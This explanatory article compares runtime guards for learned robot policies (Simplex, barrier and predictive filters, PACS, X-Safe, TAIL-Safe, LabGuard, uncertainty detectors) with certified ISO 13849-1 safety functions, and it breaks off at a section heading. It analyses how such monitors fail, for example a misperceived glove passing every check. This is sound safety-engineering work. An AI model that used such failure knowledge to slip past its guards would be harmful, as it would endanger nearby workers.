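# Runtime assurance layers for learned robot policies and what they can replace in certified safety

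## A learned policy, a guard and certified safety functions

A guard, or runtime assurance layer, checks the actions of a robot's learned policy while the robot is working and can block, change or replace them. The learned policy is a trained model that turns camera images, the robot's own state and often a written or spoken instruction into motion. Long before such policies existed, factories protected people from robots with stops, speed limits, fences and scanners. Engineers assess the reliability of these measures against published standards. Guards come from research on control and machine learning, where people collect a different kind of evidence. Anyone who puts a learned policy to work near people therefore has to determine how far a guard can replace the older measures.

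One example is a robot arm that picks mixed objects out of a bin and packs them into boxes. Its policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs robot movements. Sometimes an object jams, and a worker reaches into the bin to free it.

### From the camera to the motor

The computer that runs the policy receives images from a camera above the bin, the arm's joint angles and an instruction such as "put the bottles in the left-hand box". *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) writes the next step as $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, g)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the observations up to that moment, $o_{\le t}$, and on the goal $g$. The action might be a new gripper position a few centimetres away. The computer can be outside the factory. *Rethinking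 Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that many robot foundation models are too large to run fully on the robot and rely on cloud servers.

The guard sits between the policy and the robot. Its inputs are the proposed action, an estimate of the scene, a list of constraints, and evidence such as sensor health or an uncertainty score. According to Or, the guard can authorise the action, modify it, block it, fall back on another controller, or escalate to a person. Any action that passes goes to the robot controller, which turns target positions into joint movements and sets the motor currents through the drives.

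All of that is part of the robot's normal work, and a separate chain protects the worker. When something interrupts a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening of the bin, the curtain signals a safety controller, which acts on the drives. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook on the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, describes every safety function as such a sequence of sensor, logic and actuator. The actuator stage cuts the power. "Safe torque off" leaves the motor without energy that could turn it, while a contactor, a heavy-duty relay, opens the supply circuit. With "safe stop 1", the drive first brakes the arm and then removes the torque. An arm also needs mechanical brakes, because gravity pulls it down once the motors lose torque.

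The guard normally has no such access to the power. It can withhold a command or tell the arm to stand still, and the robot controller then holds the arm in place with the motors energised. An engineer can wire the guard's output into the safety controller so that it can also trigger a stop. Under the software rules that Hauke and colleagues describe, however, the guard may not release a stop, because safety-related signals always keep priority and programmers may not link them with ordinary signals by a logical OR. In the bin example, if the arm may move whenever "the curtain is clear OR the guard detects nobody", one wrong output from the guard can let the arm move when the curtain is not clear.

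### Risk assessment and the order of measures

The designer has to assess the risk before anyone chooses a light curtain or a guard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), also known as ISO 12100, sets out the method for all machinery and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. (A new draft was open for public comment until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), an entry in the German standards catalogue.) The assessment has to cover the whole cell, because the same arm poses a different hazard with a knife than with a suction cup. Under ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for industrial robots, an arm on its own is only "partly completed machinery", and only an application can count as validated for work alongside people.

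The designer then works through the remedies in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the machine or its operation to remove or reduce the hazard without fences or protective devices. At the bin, that could be a lighter arm, rounded gripper fingers, or a chute that lets jammed objects slide out so that nobody has to reach in. For the hazards that remain, the designer adds protective measures such as fences and light curtains. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the standards do not treat an emergency stop button as primary risk reduction, so it can only complement these measures. Information for use (signs, warning lights and the manual) comes last. Hauke and colleagues accept reliance on it only in exceptional cases, where technical protection would be unreasonably expensive.

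Some risk remains after protective measures are in place, and this is called residual risk. ISO 12100 uses the term both for the risk left after the designer's measures and for the risk left after all measures, including the training, work procedures and protective equipment that the user adds. The light curtain at the bin stops the arm when a hand comes through, but it cannot stop a glass bottle that flies out of the gripper. Hauke and colleagues note that the designer needs a solid barrier, not a light curtain, to protect against flying debris.

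If a software guard has a place in this order, it is among the protective measures. It is not inherently safe design, because it leaves the arm as strong and as fast as before. When a protective measure depends on a control system, the procedure leads to ISO 13849-1, and the designer has to specify the function and show how reliable it is. The only alternative is to treat the guard as part of the robot's ordinary software and not count it as protection, but then the assessed risk has to be acceptable without it.

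### What "certified" means

A grade under ISO 13849-1 applies to a named function, not to the whole robot. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists what the designer must write down for each function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted time between the demand and the safe state, the operating modes in which it must be active, and the conditions for a restart. The entry for the bin might require the arm to stop within 400 milliseconds (an invented figure) when anything interrupts the curtain in automatic mode, and to stay still until a worker presses a reset button.

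The designer also sets a required performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). It depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, how often or how long a person is exposed, and whether that person could get out of the way. Somebody who reaches in more than once every 15 minutes counts as frequently exposed. If the arm could also cause irreversible injury, the result is PL d where the worker has a real chance of avoiding it and PL e where avoidance is scarcely possible. According to Hauke and colleagues, the designer may count only physical means of escape when judging the chance of avoidance, not limits that a control component imposes, because the component could fail. So an unassessed guard that slows the arm near people does not lower the performance level required for the stop. For robot cells, the designer can also start from a default, which is PL d for a protective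 stop according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous when it leaves the function unable to act on demand, so a light curtain that stops the arm for no reason does not count. The middle column below lists the bands given by Hauke and colleagues, and the right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation.

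| Performance level | Average dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures are averages over many installations, so they don't mean that a single light curtain will last a thousand years. The figures for the curtain, safety controller and drives are added to get a total for the chain. One component with a poor figure can make that total unacceptable, and the designer can't calculate it if any component has no figure.

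A good total is not enough to reach the level. The structure also has to tolerate faults, and the standard sorts structures into categories. In Categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds automatic tests, but a fault can still disable the function between tests. In Category 3, no single fault disables the function, typically because two channels can each stop the arm, though some faults may go undetected and accumulate. Category 4 removes most of that risk. From Category 2 upwards, the designer also needs measures against common-cause failure, in which a single event disables both channels.

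The next step is validation, which requires analysis and at least a functional test for every category. The 2023 edition also requires a functional safety plan that sets out responsibilities and procedures from the first specification to later modifications. Anyone who replaces a sensor or edits the safety program has to repeat the relevant steps. This process is poorly suited to a component that its developers retrain every few weeks.

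### Breakdown and misjudgement

The bands describe how often a function breaks in a dangerous way, for example when a relay contact welds shut or a transistor shorts. A component can also work exactly as built and still give the wrong output for the scene. If the worker wears a grey glove and the bin is full of grey cloth bags, the policy might output a firm grasp on the glove even though the camera and computer are working correctly.

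Safety engineers have long known a related problem, which they call systematic failure. Its causes lie in the specification, design, manufacture or use of a product, and Hauke and colleagues say that even the most favourable failure figures are of no benefit against it. ISO 13849-1 addresses systematic failure through design rules, reviews and tests. A light curtain can fail this way too, for example when a worker reaches over the top. But the curtain only has to distinguish an interrupted beam from an uninterrupted one, so an engineer can go through the ways of defeating it and close them one at a time. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to defeat a system that has to tell a hand from a bag.

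Or's name for the resulting event is silent failure. The system authorises an action that the true state of the world does not allow, or for which the evidence is too thin, and everything keeps running. His example is a warehouse robot driving at 1.2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

With a delay $\tau$ of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of free space, it should not drive on. But if an out-of-date map shows the aisle as clear, the policy outputs the shortcut, the instruction is harmless, and the low-level controller accepts an ordinary speed command. A high confidence value from the policy doesn't help, because it is based on the same out-of-date map.

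This argument by Or, who heads a company called STATE16, draws on the literature and does not count how often learned components break or how often they misjudge. Still, misjudgement can be expected to dominate. A trained network does not wear out, and the computer running it breaks about as often as any other computer, so nearly all the failures that learning adds are misjudgements.

Redundancy, the standard protection against breakdowns, does little to prevent this kind of recognition error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype that runs perception and control in parallel on two small processor boards, and they present it as a path towards Category 3 and PL d. If one board fails, the other can still act, but both can mistake the glove for a bag if they run the same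 trained model on similar images.

If the worker reaches in four times an hour and a guard misses one reach in a thousand, which would be very good for a detector, it misses 0.004 reaches per hour, or one every 250 hours. That rate is 4,000 times the upper limit of PL d, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The comparison is loose, since the PL d band counts breakdowns and not every miss ends in an injury. But to get below that limit, the guard could miss no more than one reach in four million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence and no misses, would take about 12 million independent trials, or over 340 years at four an hour.

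### Four conditions for a substitute

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the key question for factories as whether certified control layers can constrain what a VLA does. The converse question is which of those layers a guard could replace. A guard may be worth having even if it replaces none of them. To replace a protective measure, it must perform the same function fast enough and independently, and be backed by comparable evidence.

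A guard performs the same function as a certified safety function only if it has the same trigger and the same reaction. The light curtain stops the arm when a body part crosses a plane. A guard that halts the arm when the policy's uncertainty score rises has a different trigger, and the score can easily be low while a hand is in the bin. Some guards have no certified counterpart to replace. Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, the avoidance of dangerous physical states such as collisions and excessive forces, from semantic safety, which depends on what the objects are and what people do with them. A guard for semantic safety might keep the arm from packing a leaking battery alongside paper, which no light curtain does.

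The response time runs from the demand until the arm has reached the safe state. It includes the camera exposure, the model's computing time, any communication with a data centre and the braking. The slowest case has to fit within the permitted time, even if the average is well below it.

Making a guard independent of the policy is harder than it looks, because the cheapest guard reuses the policy's camera, its computer and sometimes its internal features. Glare on the lens then affects both the policy's action and the guard's check on it. Using separate hardware does not guarantee independence either. Hauke and colleagues describe a two-channel arrangement of ordinary controllers that a single overvoltage in the power supply can defeat, even when the controllers are of different types.

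Comparable evidence means all the evidence that supports the curtain's stop, from the failure figure and the architecture to validation and change control, plus an argument about misjudgement that the curtain hardly needs. A detection rate from a few hundred test runs is only a small part of that. There are also few requirements yet for what evidence the learned part must provide. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

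## How the guard takes control from the policy

When a guard rejects an action, either a different controller takes over or the guard corrects the action and the policy carries on. Handing over control is the older method. It comes from software engineering, where people wanted to use complicated programs that nobody could fully verify.

### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) set out the principle of relying on a single component simple enough to verify. Sha questioned many engineers' belief that software becomes more robust if it contains several differently built versions of the same function. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the resulting Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

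Sorting a list illustrates the idea. A fast new program that may contain errors sorts the list, and a short routine checks that all the items are there and in order. If they aren't, or if the program takes too long, the system sorts the original list with bubble sort, a slow method that is easy to prove correct. The final list is always correct, so errors in the new program can only cause a delay.

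A robot cannot undo a movement, so once the arm is swinging towards a worker, the backup has to start from the arm's current position and speed. Sha calls this forward recovery, which means continuing safely from the current state instead of restoring an earlier one.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming language and compiler around this architecture, an early example of its use for robots with learned components. Their advanced controller does the work and may be a neural network or a third-party library. The safe controller performs less well, but engineers have certified that it keeps the robot within a safe region. A decision module, which also has to be certified or correct by construction, determines which of the two is in control. It repeats the same cycle at a fixed interval Δ:

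1. It reads the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings.
2. It computes whether the robot could leave the safe region before the next check.
3. If that is impossible, the advanced controller stays in control.
4. If it is possible, the safe controller takes over and brings the robot into a smaller region further from danger.
5. Once the robot is there, the advanced controller gets control back.

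Desai and colleagues added, among other things, a principled way to return control to the policy, which earlier designs lacked. The smaller region leaves a margin that keeps control from switching back and forth at a single threshold.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, so it must allow for what the policy could do before the next check. Suppose a tool moves towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and the backup can brake at 2 m/s². Braking takes $v^2/2a$, or 0.0625 metres. But the module checks only ten times a second, and the policy remains in control between checks. If the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the tool covers another 0.06 metres, reaches 0.7 m/s and then needs 0.1225 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch once less than 0.1825 metres remain, almost three times the braking distance at the current speed.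 Within that distance the policy can't move the tool towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, even if it was about to slow down.

Desai and colleagues used their system on a drone that patrols a city. An off-the-shelf flight controller overshot at high speed and hit obstacles, and a learned controller sometimes strayed dangerously from a figure-of-eight course. Both flew properly most of the time, so it was worth keeping them and adding a backup. A single backup for the whole software stack would have been hard to design and verify, so the researchers built separate modules for the motion planner, the flight controller and the battery. When the battery runs low, the safe action is to land. The conditions were easy because the obstacles stood still, the software had a map of them, and there was no wind. Desai and colleagues also assumed that the drone's state estimators were accurate within known bounds.

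### Barrier functions

An arm picking objects out of a crowded bin is near something almost all the time, so a guard that switched away from the policy at every close approach would rarely leave the policy in control. A safety filter instead corrects the action and keeps the policy in control. The best-known kind uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, where the state $x$ includes the robot's position and other relevant quantities, such as the position of a hand. The safe set consists of all states with $h(x) \ge 0$, with $h(x) = 0$ at its border.

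The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe set, $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. Near the border it may fall only slowly, and at the border it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside and always satisfies the condition stays inside. Among the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

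$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged.

For a tool at distance $d$ from a boundary, with $h = d$ and $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition limits the approach speed to $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 2$ per second and $d = 0.10$ m, the limit is 0.20 m/s. If the policy commands 0.30 m/s towards the boundary and 0.10 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 0.20 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. At 0.05 m, the limit drops to 0.10 m/s. Even if the policy keeps commanding 0.30 m/s towards the boundary, the distance shrinks as $0.10\,e^{-2t}$ and never reaches zero.

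If the camera overstates $d$ by 0.05 m, then at a true distance of 0.10 m the filter uses 0.15 m and permits 0.30 m/s. The tool crosses the boundary about 0.55 seconds later, still moving at 0.10 m/s, and keeps slowing as it approaches a point 0.05 m beyond it. The filter's log contains no violation because its own condition holds the entire time. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from every reading, but this reduces the tool's reach. If the error can be 0.05 m in either direction, the tool may stop 0.10 m short of the boundary.

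The condition also assumes that the tool can slow down as fast as the limit falls. A tool moving at the limit must decelerate at $\gamma^2 d$, which is 0.4 m/s² at 0.10 m and 4 m/s² at 1 m. An arm that can't brake that hard can reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition. Someone therefore has to prove that a suitable command exists everywhere in the safe set. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, point out that engineers often design barrier functions by hand or train them in simulation without such a proof, which leaves the functions with no formal guarantee.

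Moving people complicate this further because the limit of 0.20 m/s applies to the closing speed between the person and the tool. If a hand moves towards the tool at 1 m/s, the tool has to retreat at 0.80 m/s to meet the limit.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter runs its checks during operation and needs no barrier function. Safety filters typically verify that the robot could still reach a safe state after carrying out the proposed action (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*). The safe state is usually standstill, although whether standstill is safe depends on the task.

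The robot starts with a verified stopping plan. If the policy proposes an action that still allows another verified plan, the robot takes the action and stores the new plan. Otherwise, it follows the plan it already has. The robot therefore always has a verified plan, provided that each plan ends in a state where it can safely remain. Some predictive filters only accept or reject the policy's action, which makes them similar to Simplex. Others search for the nearest action that allows a verified plan, much as a barrier filter does. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, note that this means solving a planning problem for every proposed input.

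The predictive filter interferes less than the barrier filter near the boundary. If the time between checks is ignored, a tool that is 0.10 m from the boundary and can brake at 2 m/s² may travel at up to 0.63 m/s under the predictive filter, because it can still stop in time. The barrier filter with $\gamma = 2$ allows only 0.20 m/s. But if the camera again overstates the distance by 0.05 m, the tool crosses the true boundary at 0.45 m/s under the predictive filter, compared with 0.10 m/s under the barrier filter. It ends up equally far past the boundary in both cases, but under the predictive filter it hits whatever is there with about twenty times the kinetic energy.

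### Path-consistent filtering

These methods come from control engineering, where the designer has equations for the robot and knows the controller. Researchers working on learned policies for robot arms have less information, and their claims vary in strength. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety evidence into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. Three recent guards for arms fit these classes fairly well: the path-consistent filter (PACS) of Römer and colleagues, X-Safe, and the guard in *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026).

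| Guard | Guarantee | Test | Task success without guard | Task success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (Römer and colleagues) | Formal | Real arm, human-robot tasks | 79% | 80% |
| X-Safe (Beaudin and colleagues) | Probabilistic | Simulated arm among clutter | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| X-Safe (Beaudin and colleagues) | Probabilistic | Real arm, one obstacle | 52% | 44% |
| TAIL-Safe (Ahmed and Begum) | Empirical | Real arm, displaced objects | 20–25% | 100% |

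PACS addresses a problem that arises when a barrier filter makes the tool retreat. It guards diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations to turn random noise step by step into a short sequence of actions. Those demonstrations rarely, if ever, include an arm that a filter has pushed aside, so once a barrier filter moves the arm off its path, the camera images no longer resemble the training data and the policy's next actions become unreliable.

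PACS changes only the arm's speed, not its path. It joins the policy's next few joint positions into a smooth trajectory that respects the arm's limits. Up to a thousand times a second, it takes the next piece of this trajectory and adds a stop along the same path. It then computes every place the arm could occupy during that motion and every place the person could occupy, given the sensor delay, the largest measurement error and limits on how fast a person can move. If the two regions stay apart while the arm is moving, the arm carries out the piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check. For tasks that involve contact, the regions may overlap as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below an injury threshold. The policy receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

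Given those bounds, the guarantee is formal and holds whatever the policy outputs. Römer and colleagues tested it on sorting blocks next to a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding. In the measured feeding runs, a printed face with a cut-out mouth replaced the person. Without the filter, the policies violated the safety constraint in every run and, on average, in 56% of time steps. A step counts as a violation if a collision was possible under worst-case assumptions and the arm had more energy than the constraint allows for a collision, whether or not contact occurred. With PACS there were no violations. Any correct implementation should achieve this, because the filter enforces the same constraint that the experiment measures. The runs therefore test the code and its speed more than the assumed bounds.

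Success rates are more informative. On the sorting task, a barrier filter completed 43% of runs and PACS completed 80%. In simulation, the barrier filter averaged 4% and PACS about 70%. Römer and colleagues used a single barrier filter as their baseline, so a better-tuned one might succeed more often, but the mechanism they describe is plausible, and their plots show the arm leaving the region of the training data.

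Success also dropped in the simulations for a reason the table does not show. The simulated policies output gripper positions, but PACS needs joint angles. The conversion alone, with the filter switched off, cut average success from 91% to 70%, and from 74% to 34% on the hardest task. Braking then made little further difference. On the real arm, the policies output joint movements directly, so no conversion was needed. PACS also never lets the arm leave its path, so the arm can wait for a person to move away but will stay stopped indefinitely if an object such as a crate blocks it. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

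### X-Safe

X-Safe, by Beaudin and colleagues, is designed to keep a robot arm from hitting obstacles such as a crate. It works in configuration space, where each point represents a posture of the arm, with one coordinate per joint. The software draws 1,024 random postures around the current one and checks each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It cuts away the parts where collisions occur, which leaves a region with flat sides, and draws again. It stops when a statistical test gives 99.5% confidence that less than 2% of the remaining region is in collision. It then shortens the policy's action, without changing its direction, so that the resulting posture lies inside the region. If the test hasn't passed after 12 rounds, a backup controller moves the arm towards the centre of the region instead.

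This guarantee covers only steps where the test passes, so it doesn't cover the backup, which runs when the test hasn't passed and acted in about 4% of time steps in simulation. The confidence also declines over a sequence of actions. For ten actions, the chance that at least one region contains too many collisions can be as high as 5%. The guarantee also applies to the volume of the region, but safety depends on the one posture that the arm moves to. Beaudin and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the policy's actions are spread evenly over the region, which they call reasonable because the arm takes only one action from each region. But a policy that reaches for a can between two boxes directs the arm to a particular spot, so even a single action isn't random. Their better defence is that they take extra samples around the intended path and observed far fewer collisions than the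 2% they allowed for.

In the simulated task of picking a can from a cluttered bin, the arm was in collision in 31.3% of time steps without a guard and, with X-Safe, in 0.04% according to the results table or 0.02% according to the text. RAIL, an earlier guard that computes reachable sets with a simplified model of the arm, cut task success to 53.2%, while X-Safe reduced it by about a third as much. X-Safe intervened more often, in 54% of time steps against 22.5% for RAIL, because it also shortens harmless actions near an obstacle, which in effect slows the arm in tight places.

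Much of the advantage comes from the backup. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a plain stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles. But a backup that moves can work against the policy. On the real arm, with an obstacle in the policy's usual path, the backup repeatedly pushed the arm away and the policy brought it back. Loops like this caused the remaining failures, and successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The loss of 8 percentage points is only two runs out of 25. The unguarded arm hit something in all 25 runs and the guarded arm in none, but zero collisions in 25 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of runs (at 95% confidence).

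### TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum use "safe" differently, to mean that the policy is likely to complete its task from a given state and action. Their guard does not detect people, but it belongs here because it corrects actions much as a barrier filter does, without equations that describe the robot.

The guard scores each moment by three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network weighs these according to the phase of the task, since the gripper inevitably hides the object at the moment of grasping. The result is a score $h$, positive when things are going well. A second network estimates $Q$, roughly the lowest score still to come:

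$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\{\,h(s_t,a_t),\; 0.99\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\}$$

One bad moment later in the run is enough to make $Q$ negative now. To learn this, the network needs examples of failure, which are undesirable to collect on a real robot. Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the policy there about 500 times with displaced objects and added noise. The policy failed in around 40% of the runs.

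When $Q$ is negative, the guard shifts the action in up to ten small steps in the direction in which $Q$ rises fastest. The idea comes from Nagumo's condition, a 1942 theorem that also underlies barrier functions. Under this theorem, a system stays inside a set if its motion at the border never points outward. Applying the theorem requires a model of how the robot responds to commands. TAIL-Safe has no such model, and Ahmed and Begum say that their correction is a heuristic and their assurance is empirical.

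The jump to 100% success was measured over 50 real runs on each of two tasks, picking up a candy and placing it in a bowl. (The reported rates can't all be exact, because 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5.) The result applies to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions. Beyond that range, the predictions become unreliable. Ahmed and Begum report that even within it, the simulated copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

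TAIL-Safe compares its method with a barrier function learned from data. The barrier function recognised unsafe states very well, but in 97.4% of them its slope was almost zero, so it gave no direction for a correction. Only 6.9% of its corrections worked. TAIL-Safe scored 100% on the same measure, although the measure relied on a version of TAIL-Safe's own $Q$.

### Guards compiled from written rules

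Distances and joint angles don't capture everything a robot must avoid. In a chemistry laboratory, many of the rules exist only as sentences in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns such sentences into checks that run inside the robot's control loop.

One of their examples is a rule about hydrochloric acid, "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." A fine-tuned language model translates it into a record with fixed fields for the type of constraint, the two substances, the actions it applies to (pouring, transferring, mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response (block). A compiler turns the record into an ordinary program. When the policy proposes to pour, the program looks up what is in both containers and blocks the action if a table lists the contents as incompatible. The language model plays no part during operation,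 so an engineer can read and test every check beforehand. This review matters because, on rules from unfamiliar sources, the model reproduced the annotators' condition exactly in only 23% of cases, although some of the rest were equivalent conditions in a different form, such as "80 < temp" for "temp > 80".

All tests took place in simulation. The headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, but both figures come from guarded robots. An untuned model translated the rules for the higher figure and the full translator did so for the lower one, so the difference does not measure the effect of adding a guard. The guard also logged the unsafe events in these runs, so if a translation loses a rule, the guard neither blocks nor records breaches of it.

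Yang and colleagues compared guarded and unguarded robots in a pouring task designed to provoke mistakes. With the guard, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and task success rose from 10% to 40%. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the guard, but according to the appendix, it replays each run through the same compiled checker that the guard uses. The two robots' scores are therefore comparable, but they don't include violations that the checker has no rule for.

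A replay of 100 scripted scenarios gives the most independent count, because the script determines which cases are unsafe. LabGuard caught 41 of the 70 unsafe cases and raised 7 false alarms in the 30 safe ones. When people wrote the translations, it caught 54. The other 16 needed kinds of checks that LabGuard did not have, such as tracking the heat of a chemical reaction, so better translation would not have caught them.

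### The assumptions behind the guarantees

All these guards depend on a description of the world that they receive. SOTER relies on its state estimators, PACS on a bound for the error in the person's position, and X-Safe on a list of objects with their positions and sizes. LabGuard gets the contents of every container from the simulator, but no camera could provide that information for two beakers of clear liquid. At the packing bin, a camera and a trained network will often supply the position of the worker's hand. If that network makes the glove mistake, PACS computes no region for the hand and the arm proceeds at full speed, even though the PACS guarantee still formally holds. Simplex was meant to keep the trusted part simple, and including a trained perception network in that part removes much of the simplicity.

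The guard also needs an adequate model of how the robot moves. Zhong and colleagues state that their guard's guarantee requires the model to be conservative compared with the real robot, and that it does not cover payloads missing from the model, sensor blind spots or soft obstacles. For example, if a heavy crate reduces the robot's braking deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s², a tool moving at 0.5 m/s needs 8.3 centimetres to stop instead of 6.25.

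Even with a perfect state estimate and model, a guard enforces only the constraints it was given. A guard that only prevents collisions would still let the arm pack the leaking battery with the paper.

The computation must also finish in time. PACS has one millisecond for each check and takes 0.20 milliseconds on average, but its guarantee depends on the slowest check, and Römer and colleagues do not report how long that takes. TAIL-Safe corrects actions 20 times a second but refreshes the image scores it uses only 10 times a second, so a tool moving at 0.20 m/s travels 2 centimetres between refreshes. X-Safe switches to the backup if it runs out of time.

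The backup also has to work from every state in which the guard might call on it. Zhong and colleagues use a backup that escalates in four steps: the robot stops, backs up to the last state that offered an acceptable action, plans again, and finally calls a human operator. They require engineers to verify the stop beforehand for every state in the robot's operating range. That verification covers the braking but not what happens to the person afterwards. In the feeding task of Römer and colleagues, for example, a verified stop can leave a fork in someone's mouth.

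## How the guard measures uncertainty, and how often it is wrong

Most of the guards described so far check the policy's action against a description of the scene, so they fail when that description is wrong. A guard can also look for signs that the policy itself has become unreliable. Such a guard computes an uncertainty score, a number that should rise when the policy is likely to fail, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

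Such a guard needs no map or written rules, but it works only if the policy's failures affect the score. A policy that is wrong but confident may fail without affecting it. For example, when the policy at the packing bin mistakes the worker's glove for a cloth bag, the image, the chosen grasp and the motion can all look normal.

### Unfamiliar images

Learned policies fail more often in scenes that differ from their training data, so many detectors measure how unusual the current image is. They usually compare its embedding with embeddings from earlier runs, rather than comparing raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that the policy's own encoder produces to summarize an image.

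Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a technique called random network distillation. (Römer also led the work on PACS.) Their guard, FIPER, adds two neural networks that both take the embedding $e_t$ as input. One of them, $g$, has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same input. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on images from a few successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

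$$s_{\text{RND}}(t) = \lVert f_\theta(e_t) - g(e_t) \rVert_2$$

$f_\theta$ closely matches $g$ on images like those in the successful runs, so the score is low. The two outputs usually differ on an unfamiliar image, which raises the score. FIPER sums the scores of the most recent steps because policies can often cope with a single odd image.

Policies sometimes succeed in new conditions, so a detector that measures novelty can raise false alarms. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested two simulated mobile robots on closing a box whose size differed from those in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but three detectors that compared embeddings raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. A novelty detector can also make the opposite error and miss a failure, as with the glove, which gets a low score because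 it looks familiar.

### Scattered actions

Diffusion policies and other generative models draw their actions at random, so a guard can draw many candidates for the same image and compare them. Their variance is a poor measure of uncertainty, because a good policy may have two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. FIPER uses entropy instead. It draws between 30 and 256 candidate action sequences, divides the space that the gripper could move to into cells, and counts for each future step what fraction $p_c$ of the candidates falls into each cell $c$. The entropy of that step is

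$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and the score is the sum of $E$ over all steps in the sequence. Suppose there are 32 candidates. If 16 pass on the left through one cell and 16 on the right through another, the entropy is 1 bit. If they land in 32 different cells, it is 5 bits, even when the variance is no larger.

If all 32 candidates lead to the glove, they fall into the same cell and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. The score measures whether the candidates agree, so it can be 0 even when all of them are wrong.

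A related signal is how much the action changes when the image is shifted slightly. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested it in five simulated tasks on OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters. When they covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, task success fell from 57% to 17%. The signal was no better than chance at distinguishing the steps just before a failure from earlier steps (AUROC 0.496).

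The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Here, the comparison is between a step just before a failure and another step. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Plans that contradict each other

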